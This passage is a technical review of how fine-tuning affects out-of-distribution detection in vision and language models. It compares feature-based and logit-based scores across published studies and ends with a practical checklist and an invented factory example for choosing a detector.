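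On this model, fine-tuning lowered average AUROC by only about 0.2 points for the neighbour score, but apparently by more for the logit-based scores. With linear probing, the average was 89.4% for MSP, 89.1% for the maximum logit and 86.8% for energy. The paper's main comparison gives 87.3%, 84.7% and 82.1% for a DINOv2 classifier. These are presumably the figures after fine-tuning, because the classifier's neighbour results match the fine-tuned model's on every set. If so, the neighbour score's lead grew from 3.0 to 4.9 points over MSP and from 5.6 to 10.1 over energy.

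How the model was fine-tuned mattered more than whether it was fine-tuned. Zhao and colleagues also replaced the transformer's last block with several copies, trained each copy on a group of related classes, and adjusted how strongly the training mixes pairs of images. With these changes, the neighbour score reached an FPR95 of 17.0% and an AUROC of 95.9%, and ImageNet accuracy was 86.4%, slightly higher than with simple fine-tuning.

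### Other recent image models

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, compared many public models, including some both with and without fine-tuning on ImageNet-1k. The relative Mahalanobis distance improved on the plain distance most for models that had not been fine-tuned. On NINCO, it sometimes brought two of these, a ViT and the newer transformer EVA02, level with their fine-tuned counterparts or above them. Part of the apparent benefit of fine-tuning may therefore arise because the plain distance suits pretrained features poorly. These features contain much information unrelated to the ImageNet classes, and subtracting the background distance probably removes some of it.

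Janiak and colleagues also report average FPR95s for twelve models that finished their training on ImageNet-1k. The neighbour score averaged 40.1%, MSP 52.7% and the maximum logit 53.0%. The neighbour score beat MSP on all twelve models and beat the maximum logit on all but two, a base-size and a large ViT, both pretrained on ImageNet-21k. On the base-size ViT, the neighbour score had an FPR95 of 47.7%, against 40.7% for the maximum logit. On a CLIP backbone fine-tuned on ImageNet, the neighbour score had the lower FPR95, at 41.1% against 65.3%.

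These figures include no measurements from before fine-tuning, but they show that neighbour scores can have a large lead on fine-tuned transformers. The weak neighbour results on fine-tuned ViTs in other papers, such as the one that introduced NNGuide, may be due to particular models rather than to fine-tuning in general.

Ming and Li (2023) studied lighter tuning of CLIP in *How Does Fine-Tuning Impact Out-of-Distribution Detection for Vision-Language Models?*, adapting it to new tasks with a few images per class. They recommend maximum concept matching, a score that compares the image's feature with CLIP's text features for the class names, which serve as prototypes. Prompt learning, which trains a few input vectors and keeps CLIP's own weights fixed, improved detection over untuned CLIP.

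### Text from a new domain and text from new classes

Tests on language models show most clearly where fine-tuning helps and where it hurts. In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?*, Uppaal, Hu and Li (2023) fine-tuned all layers of RoBERTa-base, a pretrained language model, for ten epochs. Before and after fine-tuning, they tested the same detectors on two kinds of OOD text. The first kind came from a different domain, meaning a different dataset with its own subject matter and style. For the second, they split one collection of news items by topic and treated some of the topics as OOD. The table gives AUROCs for fine-tuning with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

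| ID texts and OOD texts | Novelty | Neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts, inference problems (RTE) | domain | 100.0 → 92.2 | 100.0 → 94.5 |
| Newsgroup posts, film reviews (IMDB) | domain | 98.8 → 95.1 | 99.0 → 96.1 |
| Film reviews (IMDB), short film reviews (SST-2) | domain | 96.7 → 86.5 | 99.6 → 89.3 |
| News topics, other news topics | classes | 81.6 → 92.5 | 55.0 → 87.7 |

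Fine-tuning made detection worse on all eight pairs with a change of domain, including five not shown in the table. It helped a great deal with new classes in the same domain, where the Mahalanobis distance's score rose from little better than chance to 87.7%.

The third row is a special case because both collections hold film reviews, which the classifier sorts into positive and negative. An SST-2 review therefore belongs to one of the known classes, and a detector should accept it under the definition of OOD used for image benchmarks. By that definition, the drop from 96.7% to 86.5% is arguably an improvement.

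### One cluster that splits into many

Uppaal and colleagues attribute the pattern to how the features cluster. In the frozen model, all newsgroup posts form one tight cluster. The class means are on average only 1.5 degrees apart, while a typical post lies 4.3 degrees from the mean of its own class, so the twenty topics overlap almost completely. Texts from another domain form a separate cluster, so a detector only has to check whether a text falls outside the newsgroup cluster. CTM would presumably do well here too, since its twenty prototypes would be nearly the same vector.

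After ten epochs of fine-tuning, the class means are 92 degrees apart and a typical post is 14 degrees from its own class mean. The network now sorts every text into one of the topics, including texts from other sources. These end up between the most similar topics, closer to some of the posts than before.

When new topics come from the same news source, the frozen model places known and unknown topics in the same cluster, so distance barely distinguishes them. Fine-tuning pulls the known topics apart from each other, and the unknown topics no longer overlap with them. Uppaal and colleagues found that the average OOD text was 0.1 degrees further from its nearest class mean than the average ID text before fine-tuning, and 12 degrees further after one epoch.

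The same measurements show that tighter clusters don't guarantee better detection. Between the first and tenth epochs on the newsgroup posts, the typical distance between a post and its class mean shrank from 24 degrees to 14, and the average gap between ID texts and RTE texts grew from 27 to 30. Yet the neighbour score's FPR95 rose from 33% to 41%. The average gap can widen while a minority of the OOD texts end up inside the clusters, and the FPR95 depends on that minority.

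The clusters also affect the choice of $k$. Uppaal and colleagues found that $k$ = 1 worked best for every training loss and both kinds of novelty. Larger values still worked well until $k$ reached the size of a class, about 400 to 600 posts. Performance then dropped, because beyond that size even an ordinary post's $k$-th neighbour comes from another class. The frozen model showed no such drop, because it has no class clusters. The smallest $k$ probably works best because an ordinary post almost always has at least one close match, whereas a text that falls between two topics often has none.

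### What happens during fine-tuning

Uppaal and colleagues also tested the model after every epoch, so the absolute loss can be separated from the relative one. The first row of the table shows accuracy on newsgroup posts, and the other rows show AUROCs for newsgroup posts against RTE.

| | Frozen | 1 epoch | 10 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | – | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| Neighbours | 100.0 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
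| Mahalanobis | 100.0 | 96.1 | 94.5 |
| MSP | – | 75.7 | 83.3 |
| Energy | – | 84.9 | 85.3 |

The neighbour score's AUROC fell by 7.8 points, 6.6 of them in the first epoch. It hardly changed after that, but the score's lead over MSP halved, from 17.7 points to 8.9, because MSP improved. Both distance-based scores were still well ahead of both logit-based ones.

Uppaal and colleagues recommend stopping fine-tuning early as a compromise between detection and accuracy. This would help little on this task, because most of the loss in detection performance occurs before the first point where training could be stopped. It helps more with a variant that continues RoBERTa's pretraining on the newsgroup posts before fine-tuning. With that variant, the Mahalanobis detector's score fell from 95.5% after one epoch to 91.9% after ten, while accuracy rose from 80.7% to 86.1%.

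A frozen RoBERTa can be used to detect almost perfectly that a text is not a newsgroup post, but it is much less accurate than a fine-tuned model at classifying posts by newsgroup. With linear probing, the best version of the model labelled 61% of the posts correctly after 100 epochs, compared with 86% after ten epochs of full fine-tuning.

Other ways of tuning a language model have different effects. Barkley and colleagues reproduce results by Xu and colleagues (2021) for BERT, an older model, all with the same Mahalanobis detector. One test used requests to a digital assistant whose intent was not on the system's list, and the other used texts from a different source. Further pretraining on ID text, without labels, changed the AUROC little, from 76.7% to 77.8% on the requests and from 93.3% to 93.6% on the other texts. Adding a stage that taught BERT to tell ID text from unrelated text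 raised the AUROCs to 82.1% and 98.1%. This stage rewards the model for keeping the information that a domain detector needs, so the improvement is unsurprising, even though training on topic labels makes detection worse.

Barkley and colleagues got much of the same gain without changing BERT's weights. They averaged the vectors of all the words in a text and fitted a single Gaussian to these averages, ignoring the classes. That gave 79.1% on the requests and 96.5% on the other texts.

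According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), the study *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* found that large language models detect OOD text well without fine-tuning, that fine-tuning on ID text can improve detection further, and that a simple cosine distance works very well. Barkley and colleagues tested a frozen four-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B, using the same averaging and single Gaussian. It reached 90.3% on the assistant requests, well above the best fine-tuned BERT, but its 95.1% on the texts from other sources was below the best fine-tuned BERT's result. They didn't fine-tune Qwen3, so this comparison doesn't show how fine-tuning would affect it.

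### How much data the fine-tuning uses

Dong, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-shot Out-of-Distribution Detection*, adapted a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k, using from two images per class up to the whole training set. The table gives the AUROC of the neighbour score on the frozen backbone and after full fine-tuning, with the same number of stored images for each. The OOD images are Tiny ImageNet for CIFAR-100, and four collections of nature photographs, scenes and textures for the other two datasets.

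| Images per class | ImageNet-1k | Food-101 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85.9 → 76.0 | 99.7 → 96.0 | 71.3 → 61.2 |
| 4 | 87.2 → 83.1 | 99.6 → 97.9 | 74.2 → 68.5 |
| 8 | 86.7 → 86.1 | 99.7 → 98.8 | 76.2 → 74.5 |
| 16 | 86.6 → 87.7 | 99.7 → 99.4 | 78.5 → 76.7 |
| All | 85.4 → 90.4 | 99.3 → 99.2 | 83.7 → 84.2 |

With two images per class, full fine-tuning lowered detection scores by about ten points on ImageNet-1k and on CIFAR-100. The drop shrank steadily as the training data grew, and with all the data, fine-tuning raised the score on ImageNet-1k by five points. Two images can't show what varies within a class, so a network that adjusts all its weights to fit them will probably learn details peculiar to those two images. Classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 was also poor with two images per class, at 21% against 30% for linear probing, but with all the data it reached 84.5% against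 61.1%.

The size of the feature bank can distort such comparisons. On CIFAR-100, the frozen backbone reaches 83.7% when the bank holds the whole training set, and full fine-tuning with all the data adds half a point. Dong and colleagues put the frozen backbone at about 71%, which matches the result with two stored images per class. Fine-tuning appears to gain 13 points when compared with that lower figure.

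Dong and colleagues also tried two lighter methods that leave the pretrained weights fixed. *Adapters* are small trainable modules between the layers, and *visual prompts* are a few trainable vectors that the network processes along with the image. With 16 images per class, adapters gave the best neighbour scores of all, at 89.2% on ImageNet-1k and 81.2% on CIFAR-100. With all the data, full fine-tuning did better than both on ImageNet-1k.

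However, features can change even when the backbone's weights stay fixed. With visual prompts trained on all of CIFAR-100, the neighbour score was 74.0%, almost ten points below the frozen backbone and about ten below full fine-tuning. Training fewer parameters can evidently disturb the features more than full fine-tuning does.

### Novel classes the backbone saw in pretraining

Miyai and colleagues tested OOD classes that the backbone had already seen in pretraining. They used backbones pretrained on ImageNet-1k, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and photographs from up to 30 ImageNet classes as OOD inputs. Some backbones were pretrained with ImageNet's labels, and the others on the images alone, using BYOL, SwAV, MoCo v2 or DINO. The table gives AUROCs.

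| Backbone and pretraining | Neighbours, frozen | MSP, linear probing | MSP, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, labels | 100.0 | 95.8 | 97.1 |
| ResNet-50, BYOL | 100.0 | 86.0 | 95.7 |
| ResNet-50, SwAV | 100.0 | 81.1 | 94.2 |
| ResNet-50, MoCo v2 | 100.0 | 69.4 | 93.0 |
| ViT-S, labels | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.4 |
| ViT-S, DINO | 100.0 | 80.0 | 99.1 |

With linear probing, the choice of pretraining made a difference of 26 points for the ResNet-50, although all four classifiers were about equally accurate on CIFAR-10. Full fine-tuning cut the difference to four points.

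Miyai and colleagues attribute the first result to how pretraining arranges the familiar classes. Pretraining with labels gathers each class into a compact group, and these groups mostly lie outside the regions that the new classifier assigns to its ten classes. Pretraining without labels scatters the images of each class, so some fall inside those regions and get high confidence. They attribute the second result to forgetting, meaning that full fine-tuning erases what the backbone had learned about the familiar classes. MSP improved on every backbone, so any forgetting did not harm this score.

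The neighbour score was not tested after full fine-tuning, but its lead over MSP on the MoCo v2 backbone must have shrunk by more than 23 points. Before fine-tuning, its AUROC was 30.6 points higher than MSP's. MSP's AUROC then rose to 93.0%, so even a perfect AUROC of 100% would put the neighbour score only 7.0 points ahead.

The perfect scores call for some caution because Miyai and colleagues enlarged the CIFAR images from 32 to 224 pixels wide and compared them with ordinary ImageNet photographs. A detector could therefore succeed just by telling blurred images from sharp ones. (Barkley and colleagues rule this out in their own tests by first shrinking every image to the same low resolution.) The lead over MSP was smaller when the ID data was Caltech-101, a collection of ordinary photographs of objects. It was 0.4 points for the ResNet-50 pretrained with labels and 11 points for MoCo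 v2.

The lead also depended on the OOD images. When Miyai and colleagues used CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, whose images are as blurred as those in CIFAR-10, the neighbour score on the frozen ResNet-50 with label pretraining fell to 81.6%, while MSP with linear probing reached 88.3%. ViM, which uses both features and logits, did well on both kinds of OOD images, scoring 89.9% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on the ImageNet photographs.

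### The case for fine-tuning on near-OOD inputs

The best-known evidence in favour of fine-tuning comes from an older paper, *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) fully fine-tuned an ImageNet-21k-pretrained ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as a near-OOD set. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 95.5% and MSP reached 91.9%, compared with about 85% for the best earlier result. With the two datasets swapped, the scores were 98.4% and 97.7%.

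These results show that a prototype score can work very well on a fine-tuned transformer and beat MSP there, but they don't show that it works better than on the same transformer without fine-tuning. Fort and colleagues' evidence for that is a two-dimensional plot of two known classes, sunflowers and turtles, and one novel class, automobiles. The pretrained model separates the three classes well, but the Mahalanobis scores set the automobiles apart only after fine-tuning. The plot gives no AUROC, and it uses the plain Mahalanobis distance. Janiak and colleagues found that correcting this distance helps most on models without fine-tuning.

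Fort and colleagues measured detection at two stages of fine-tuning. They stopped one copy of the ViT early, at 88.7% accuracy on CIFAR-100, and trained another to 91.0%. With more fine-tuning, detection performance rose from 93.1% to 95.5% for the Mahalanobis distance and from 88.8% to 91.9% for MSP. MSP gained slightly more, so the Mahalanobis distance's lead narrowed by less than a point.

Barkley and colleagues set out to show that fine-tuning is unnecessary for this task. Their detector, ReSCOPED, uses a small diffusion model to learn what typical features look like, and needs no labels. On features from the frozen DINOv3-L, the large version of DINOv2's successor, it reached 94.3% with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD, close to the fine-tuned ViT. But DINOv3-L is larger and much newer than that ViT, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. Model size has a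 large effect here. With CIFAR-10 as ID and CIFAR-100 as OOD, a single Gaussian fitted to frozen features reached 86.4% on the small DINOv3, 92.3% on the base version and 97.0% on the large one. The fine-tuned ViT-B/16 scored higher than all three, at 98.4%.

### Why the results disagree

The table shows, in AUROC points, the comparisons that allow both measurements. The distance-based score is the Mahalanobis distance for the ViT-B/16 and the neighbour score everywhere else.

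| Model and data | States compared | Change in own AUROC | Change in lead over MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, ImageNet-1k | frozen, full | −0.2 | +1.9 |
| ViT, ImageNet-1k, 2 images per class | frozen, full | −9.9 | +4.5 |
| ViT, ImageNet-1k, all images | frozen, full | +5.0 | +9.5 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100, 2 images per class | frozen, full | −10.1 | −4.0 |
| ViT, CIFAR-100, all images | frozen, full | +0.5 | −0.2 |
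| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | stopped early, full | +2.5 | −0.6 |
| RoBERTa, newsgroup posts and RTE | 1 epoch, 10 epochs | −1.2 | −8.8 |

The two columns are largely unrelated. In the second row, the neighbour score fell by almost ten points, but its lead over MSP grew because MSP fell by more than fourteen.

The amount of data explains the largest absolute losses in the image tests, and the type of novelty explains why the text results are split. Fine-tuning on labels strengthens the differences between the labelled classes but doesn't train the network to preserve other differences. New classes from the same source tend to differ from the known classes in much the same ways as the known classes differ from each other, so they become easier to detect. A change of domain shows up in style, format or vocabulary, which the network isn't trained to distinguish.

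The lead over MSP depends mostly on how fine-tuning affects MSP. In all three ImageNet rows, MSP was better with linear probing than after full fine-tuning. In the ViT-B/16 and RoBERTa rows it improved as training went on, and with MoCo v2 it improved greatly. The overlap between pretraining and the task may explain the difference. Linear probing on DINOv2 already labels 82% of ImageNet correctly, so full fine-tuning has less to add and may mainly make the classifier overconfident. RoBERTa's features barely separate the newsgroup topics at first, so fine-tuning can improve its classifier, and with it MSP, much more.

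## Choosing a detector for a fine-tuned model

Fine-tuning improved detection on some models and worsened it on others, so anyone who fine-tunes a model needs to test detection on it afterwards. This takes little work because most of the detectors need only one pass over the training images.

### Checking a model after fine-tuning

1. Pass the training images through the tuned model and recompute everything the detectors store, including class means, covariances, the feature bank and NNGuide's stored confidences.
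2. Reset each detector's threshold on held-out ID inputs.
3. Collect novel inputs of the kinds the system is likely to meet, and compare several scores on each kind separately.
4. Run the same feature-based detectors on a frozen copy of the pretrained backbone, with its own prototypes, feature bank and thresholds.

Recomputing the prototypes after fine-tuning is easy to forget, because the old ones still have the right number of entries and the program runs without an error. Suppose the mean dog feature was (1, 0) before fine-tuning and is (0.2, 1) afterwards. A typical dog now has a cosine of only about 0.2 with the old prototype, so the detector may flag most dogs as out-of-distribution.

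For the third step, a reasonable set of scores is MSP, energy, CTM, nearest neighbours, and the Mahalanobis distance with and without normalised features. The novel inputs should include new classes from the same source as the training data and inputs from other sources, since fine-tuning can improve detection of one and worsen detection of the other. Holding out some classes before fine-tuning provides the new classes. *Beyond the Class Subspace* holds out about a third of the classes in each of its datasets. If the final model has to be trained on every class, a second copy fine-tuned without the held-out classes can be tested in its place.

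Small differences in AUROC between scores may be noise. With 200 familiar and 200 novel images, an AUROC of 90% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. It's also safer to choose a score using one set of novel inputs and measure its performance on another.

The table gives likely explanations for different patterns of results.

| Result | Likely explanation | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| CTM does badly on the tuned model, but neighbours or normalised Mahalanobis do well | The features still separate novel inputs, but class means describe the classes poorly | Change the score |
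| All feature-based scores are worse on the tuned model than on the frozen copy | Fine-tuning moved novel features closer to familiar ones | Detect with the frozen copy, or use earlier layers |
| Feature-based scores are as good as before, but energy now beats them | The classifier's logits have become more informative | Use energy or NNGuide |
| The frozen copy is better on other sources, the tuned model on new classes | Fine-tuning strengthened class differences and weakened others | Use both models |
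| Every score does badly on both models | The backbone misses the relevant differences, or the "novel" images show known classes | Inspect the images, then try a larger backbone |

### Detecting with a frozen copy

A system can take its labels from the tuned model and its detection scores from the frozen one. Every input then goes through both networks, and the detector compares the input's feature from the frozen network with prototypes or stored examples from the same network. Fine-tuning can neither damage nor improve this detector.

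*Beyond the Class Subspace* shows both sides of this. It uses the small version of DINOv2 on eight datasets, each with one kind of image, such as tissue slides, satellite pictures or food. The table gives average AUROCs for images from other domains and for held-out classes from the same dataset.

| Model and score | Other domains | Held-out classes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, Mahalanobis | 99.6 | 62.3 |
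| Fine-tuned, Mahalanobis | 91.4 | 72.7 |
| Fine-tuned, neighbours | 87.7 | 72.6 |
| Fine-tuned, ViM | 91.7 | 75.3 |
| Fine-tuned, energy | 79.8 | 72.6 |

The frozen model was almost perfect at recognising images from other domains, but it did ten points worse than the tuned model on held-out classes when both used the same score. This matches the earlier results on text. After fine-tuning, the Mahalanobis distance still beat energy by almost 12 points on other domains, so a frozen copy can be worth adding even when the feature-based score beats energy on the tuned model.

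One way to get both advantages is to flag an input if either detector flags it, but the thresholds then have to change. If each detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, the two together may wrongly flag up to 10%. Setting each to accept 97.5% limits the combined rate to at most 5%.

The main drawback of using the original backbone for detection is a second forward pass, which roughly doubles the computation if both networks are the same size. The system must also hold two sets of weights in memory. A model tuned with adapters avoids most of the extra memory, because switching the adapters off restores the original backbone, but it still needs the second pass. A linear probe needs neither the second pass nor the extra memory, because its backbone is frozen.

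Published timings for detectors on frozen models can understate the time this option takes. Barkley and colleagues report that their diffusion-based detector adds only 5.4 milliseconds per input to Qwen3-4B. That figure covers only the detector, because the frozen language model has already computed the features for its own use. When the language model has been fine-tuned, computing the frozen features requires a full extra pass through the original model.

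A smaller frozen backbone takes less compute, but probably only works for far OOD. With a single Gaussian fitted to features from the small DINOv3, Barkley and colleagues reached an AUROC of 99.7% for CIFAR-10 against house numbers. With ImageNet-200 as ID and NINCO as near OOD, the small model reached only 70.0%, compared with 80.0% for the base model and 90.8% for the large one.

### Keeping pretrained information during fine-tuning

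Another way to avoid the second pass is to make the tuned model keep some of what the frozen one represents. *Beyond the Class Subspace* proposes teacher-guided training, which uses a frozen DINOv2 as a teacher during fine-tuning only. If $u(x)$ is the teacher's feature for a training image and $\bar u$ is the mean of these features, the target is

$$t(x) = (I - P_{\text{cls}})(u(x)-\bar u)$$

where $P_{\text{cls}}$ projects onto the directions in which the teacher's class means differ. What remains describes style, texture and other details that don't separate the classes. A small extra module learns to predict the direction of $t(x)$ from the tuned model's feature, so that feature has to retain these details. After training, the teacher and the extra module are no longer needed.

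For a ResNet-50 that started from ImageNet weights, the method raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance from 91.2% to 95.6% on other domains and from 72.4% to 77.6% on held-out classes. On DINOv2 itself, the gains were only 0.6 and 1.3 points. The paper suggests that a teacher and student with the same starting weights have little complementary information. A frozen copy of DINOv2 therefore remains far better than the tuned model at recognising other domains.

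Teacher-guided training requires repeating the fine-tuning, and it had little effect on accuracy on most of the datasets. The clear exception was a dataset of yoga poses, where accuracy fell by 4.1 points.

### Filtering features with PCA

A much cheaper change is to remove some directions from the tuned model's features before computing a score. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier do this with PCA in two main ways. The *global* projection keeps the directions in which the training features vary most:

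$$\hat z = PP^\top(z-\mu)+\mu$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of all training features, and the columns of $P$ are the leading principal directions, enough of them to preserve a chosen share of the variance. The *class-predicted* projection uses the mean and principal directions of the predicted class $c$ alone:

$$\hat z_c = P_cP_c^\top(z-\mu_c)+\mu_c$$

On VGG-13 trained from scratch, global projection helped CTM and NNGuide with mid OOD. On the fine-tuned ViT, both global and class-predicted projection helped GradNorm and kernel PCA, which do not rely on class prototypes, and the class-predicted version helped GradNorm most. The reported gains on the ViT do not include CTM or NNGuide.

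Class-predicted projection could make CTM miss novel inputs. Suppose the predicted class has its mean at (3, 0) and varies only along the first axis, and a novel input has the feature (2, 4). The projection changes the feature to (2, 0), so its cosine with the class mean rises from 0.45 to 1. A reconstruction score would easily flag the same input, because the projection removes a component of length 4.

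This also casts doubt on the explanation for GradNorm's improvement. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier argue that class-predicted projection removes most of a novel feature's magnitude, which would lower its GradNorm score. But the formula adds the class mean back, so a feature with no component along the class's main directions becomes the class mean itself. GradNorm would normally give the class mean a high score, so this mechanism doesn't explain the improvement, though the improvement may be real.

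Global projection carries a similar risk if it removes the directions that distinguish novel inputs. In the earlier example of leftover pretrained directions, the dog and the fox had cosines of 0.95 and 0.60 with the dog weights. Removing the leftover part would give both a cosine of 1. The residual score and ViM, which did well on the same ViT, use the directions that such a projection discards.

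The extra computation is one or two small matrix multiplications per input, although the benchmark didn't measure the time. Class-specific projections take more memory. With 1,000 classes, features of 768 numbers and 50 directions per class, they need about 154 megabytes at four bytes per number.

### Using several layers

Fine-tuning may also leave useful information in earlier layers after the last one has lost it. Prototype Fusion, which Gul and colleagues published in March 2026, averages CTM-style scores from several depths. If $z_\ell$ is the input's feature at layer $\ell$, averaged over all positions in the image, and $\mu_{\ell,k}$ is the mean of class $k$'s normalised features at that layer, the score with layer weights $w_\ell$ is

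$$S(x)=\frac{\sum_\ell w_\ell\,\max_k\cos(z_\ell,\mu_{\ell,k})}{\sum_\ell w_\ell}$$

In an invented example with two layers, a dog's cosine similarities to its nearest prototypes are 0.90 in the first layer and 0.97 in the last, and a fox's are 0.70 and 0.95. The last layer separates them by only 0.02, but their averages across the two layers, 0.935 and 0.825, differ by 0.11.

Gul and colleagues used the last three stages of each network and got the best results by weighting them equally. Using three stages also worked better than using only the last one when the in-distribution data was CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. Five to ten percent of the training images were enough for good prototypes. The method needs no second pass, and its prototypes for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet take about 14 megabytes, compared with 8 for CTM.

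It works much better on inputs that look different from the training data than on similar ones. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC was 96.3% on house numbers, well above MSP's 79.8%. On CIFAR-10, which is near OOD for this network, its AUROC was 67.6%, below MSP's 75.7%.

The ImageNet results are harder to trust. Prototype Fusion reached an average AUROC of 87.0% on a ResNet-50, but energy got only 50.3%, about chance, and ReAct got 26.6%, far below chance. Sun and colleagues and Park and colleagues got between 86% and 91% with energy on their ResNet-50s, so something probably went wrong with the logits in this comparison. Even here, LaREx, a detector that estimates the density of features under random dropout, had a higher average AUROC than Prototype Fusion, at 89.0%, though its FPR95 was slightly worse.

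These tests used only convolutional networks and did not compare any network before and after fine-tuning. The method is worth trying on a fine-tuned transformer, but there is no direct evidence that it repairs the damage fine-tuning can do.

### Training with prototypes

The remaining option is to train the network so that prototypes describe its classes well. CIDER, from 2022, learns one prototype per class and pulls each image's feature towards the prototype of its class and away from the others. PALM, from 2024, uses several prototypes per class, which suits classes whose features form more than one cluster.

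PALM gives every class the same number of prototypes. In *Learning with Adaptive Prototype Manifolds for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Peng, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue that this causes problems. They found that in a PALM network trained on CIFAR-100 with six prototypes per class, 55 of the 600 prototypes nearly coincided with one from another class. The overlapping pairs of classes included leopards and tigers, and roses and tulips.

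Their method, APEX, chooses the number separately for each class before training. It takes DINOv2 features of the class's $n_c$ training images, fits Gaussian mixtures with different numbers of components $m$, and picks the one that minimises

$$N(m)\ln n_c - 2\ln \hat L_c(m)$$

where $N(m)$ is the number of parameters in the mixture and $\hat L_c(m)$ is the likelihood of the features under the best fit. An extra component must therefore improve the fit enough to justify its parameters. The network then trains with that many prototypes per class.

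At test time, APEX goes back to one mean per class. It computes the Mahalanobis distance $d_c(x)$ to each mean and reduces it for classes with good prototypes:

$$D_{\text{APEX}}(x)=\min_c\frac{d_c(x)}{1+\alpha\,\text{Conf}(c)}$$

A larger value means a more novel input. $\text{Conf}(c)$ is higher when the class's prototypes lie close to their own images and far from other classes' prototypes. It also rises with the number of prototypes, even if their quality stays the same, so APEX can be more likely to accept inputs near a class merely because that class is varied.

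Peng and colleagues report average AUROCs of 97.67% on CIFAR-10 and 94.26% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table covers the two datasets that have full results for all three methods. It gives FPR95 and then AUROC, both averaged here across the OOD sets. "Contrastive" refers to a network trained with supervised contrastive learning that uses the nearest-neighbour score.

| Method | CIFAR-100, ResNet-34 | ImageNet-100, pretrained ResNet-50 |
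|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 60.2 / 86.1 | 37.9 / 92.7 |
| CIDER | 47.0 / 87.2 | 37.5 / 93.1 |
| PALM | 33.4 / 92.5 | 33.9 / 93.8 |
| APEX | 27.7 / 93.9 | 32.6 / 94.2 |

(Some of the averages printed in the paper don't match the individual results. On CIFAR-100 it prints 92.91% for APEX, about a point too low, and on ImageNet-100 it prints 93.55% for PALM, which makes APEX's lead look larger than it is.)

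The CIFAR networks appear to have been trained from scratch, for 500 epochs. On ImageNet-100, all the methods fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50, and APEX beat PALM by less than half a point of AUROC. That comparison includes neither ordinary fine-tuning nor the frozen backbone, so it doesn't show how much prototype training improves on these simpler options. None of the tests used a transformer.

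The evidence for APEX's individual parts is also weak. Randomly reassigning the prototype counts chosen for each class to other classes lowered the reported CIFAR-100 average from 92.60% to 92.41%, and adding the confidence adjustment raised it from 92.60% to 92.91%. Both changes are smaller than the reported standard deviation of more than half a point.

Compact classes don't guarantee good detection either. When *Beyond the Class Subspace* trained a ResNet-50 on its single-domain datasets with the supervised contrastive loss instead of ordinary training, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance fell from 91.2% to 85.9% on other domains and from 72.4% to 60.2% on held-out classes. Prototype training adds no overhead at test time, but it requires retraining the model, so it makes most sense for a model that needs retraining anyway.

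### A worked decision

All the numbers in this example are invented. A factory fine-tunes a vision transformer to sort photographs of machine parts into 40 types. The factory expects novel inputs of two kinds, new types of part and unrelated images such as hands, packaging and empty trays. Out of every 10,000 photographs, 60 show new types of part and 40 are unrelated images, which are far OOD.

The engineers rebuild the prototypes, reset the thresholds and get the results below. The last row shows the results of flagging a photograph if either detector does, with each threshold set to accept 97.5% of familiar parts. Every row therefore has about 495 false alarms or fewer.

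| Detector | AUROC, new parts | AUROC, unrelated | New parts caught, of 60 | Unrelated caught, of 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, tuned model | 86 | 91 | 30 | 26 |
| CTM, tuned model | 84 | 86 | 27 | 20 |
| Normalised Mahalanobis, tuned model | 85 | 88 | 28 | 22 |
| CTM, frozen copy | 66 | 98 | 9 | 38 |
| Energy (tuned) or CTM (frozen) | – | – | 26 | 37 |

CTM trails energy by five points on unrelated images. A different feature-based score closes only part of the gap, so the class means don't fully explain it. The frozen copy reaches 98% with the same score on the same photographs, which suggests that fine-tuning is the cause. But the frozen copy can't replace the tuned model's detector, because it misses 51 of the 60 new parts.

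That leaves energy alone or the combination. The combination misses 3 unrelated images instead of 14, but 34 new parts instead of 30, and it roughly doubles the computation. If a photograph of a hand could start a machine, the combination is easily worth the extra computation. If unrelated images do no harm and the factory mainly wants to catch new parts, energy alone is better and needs less computation.
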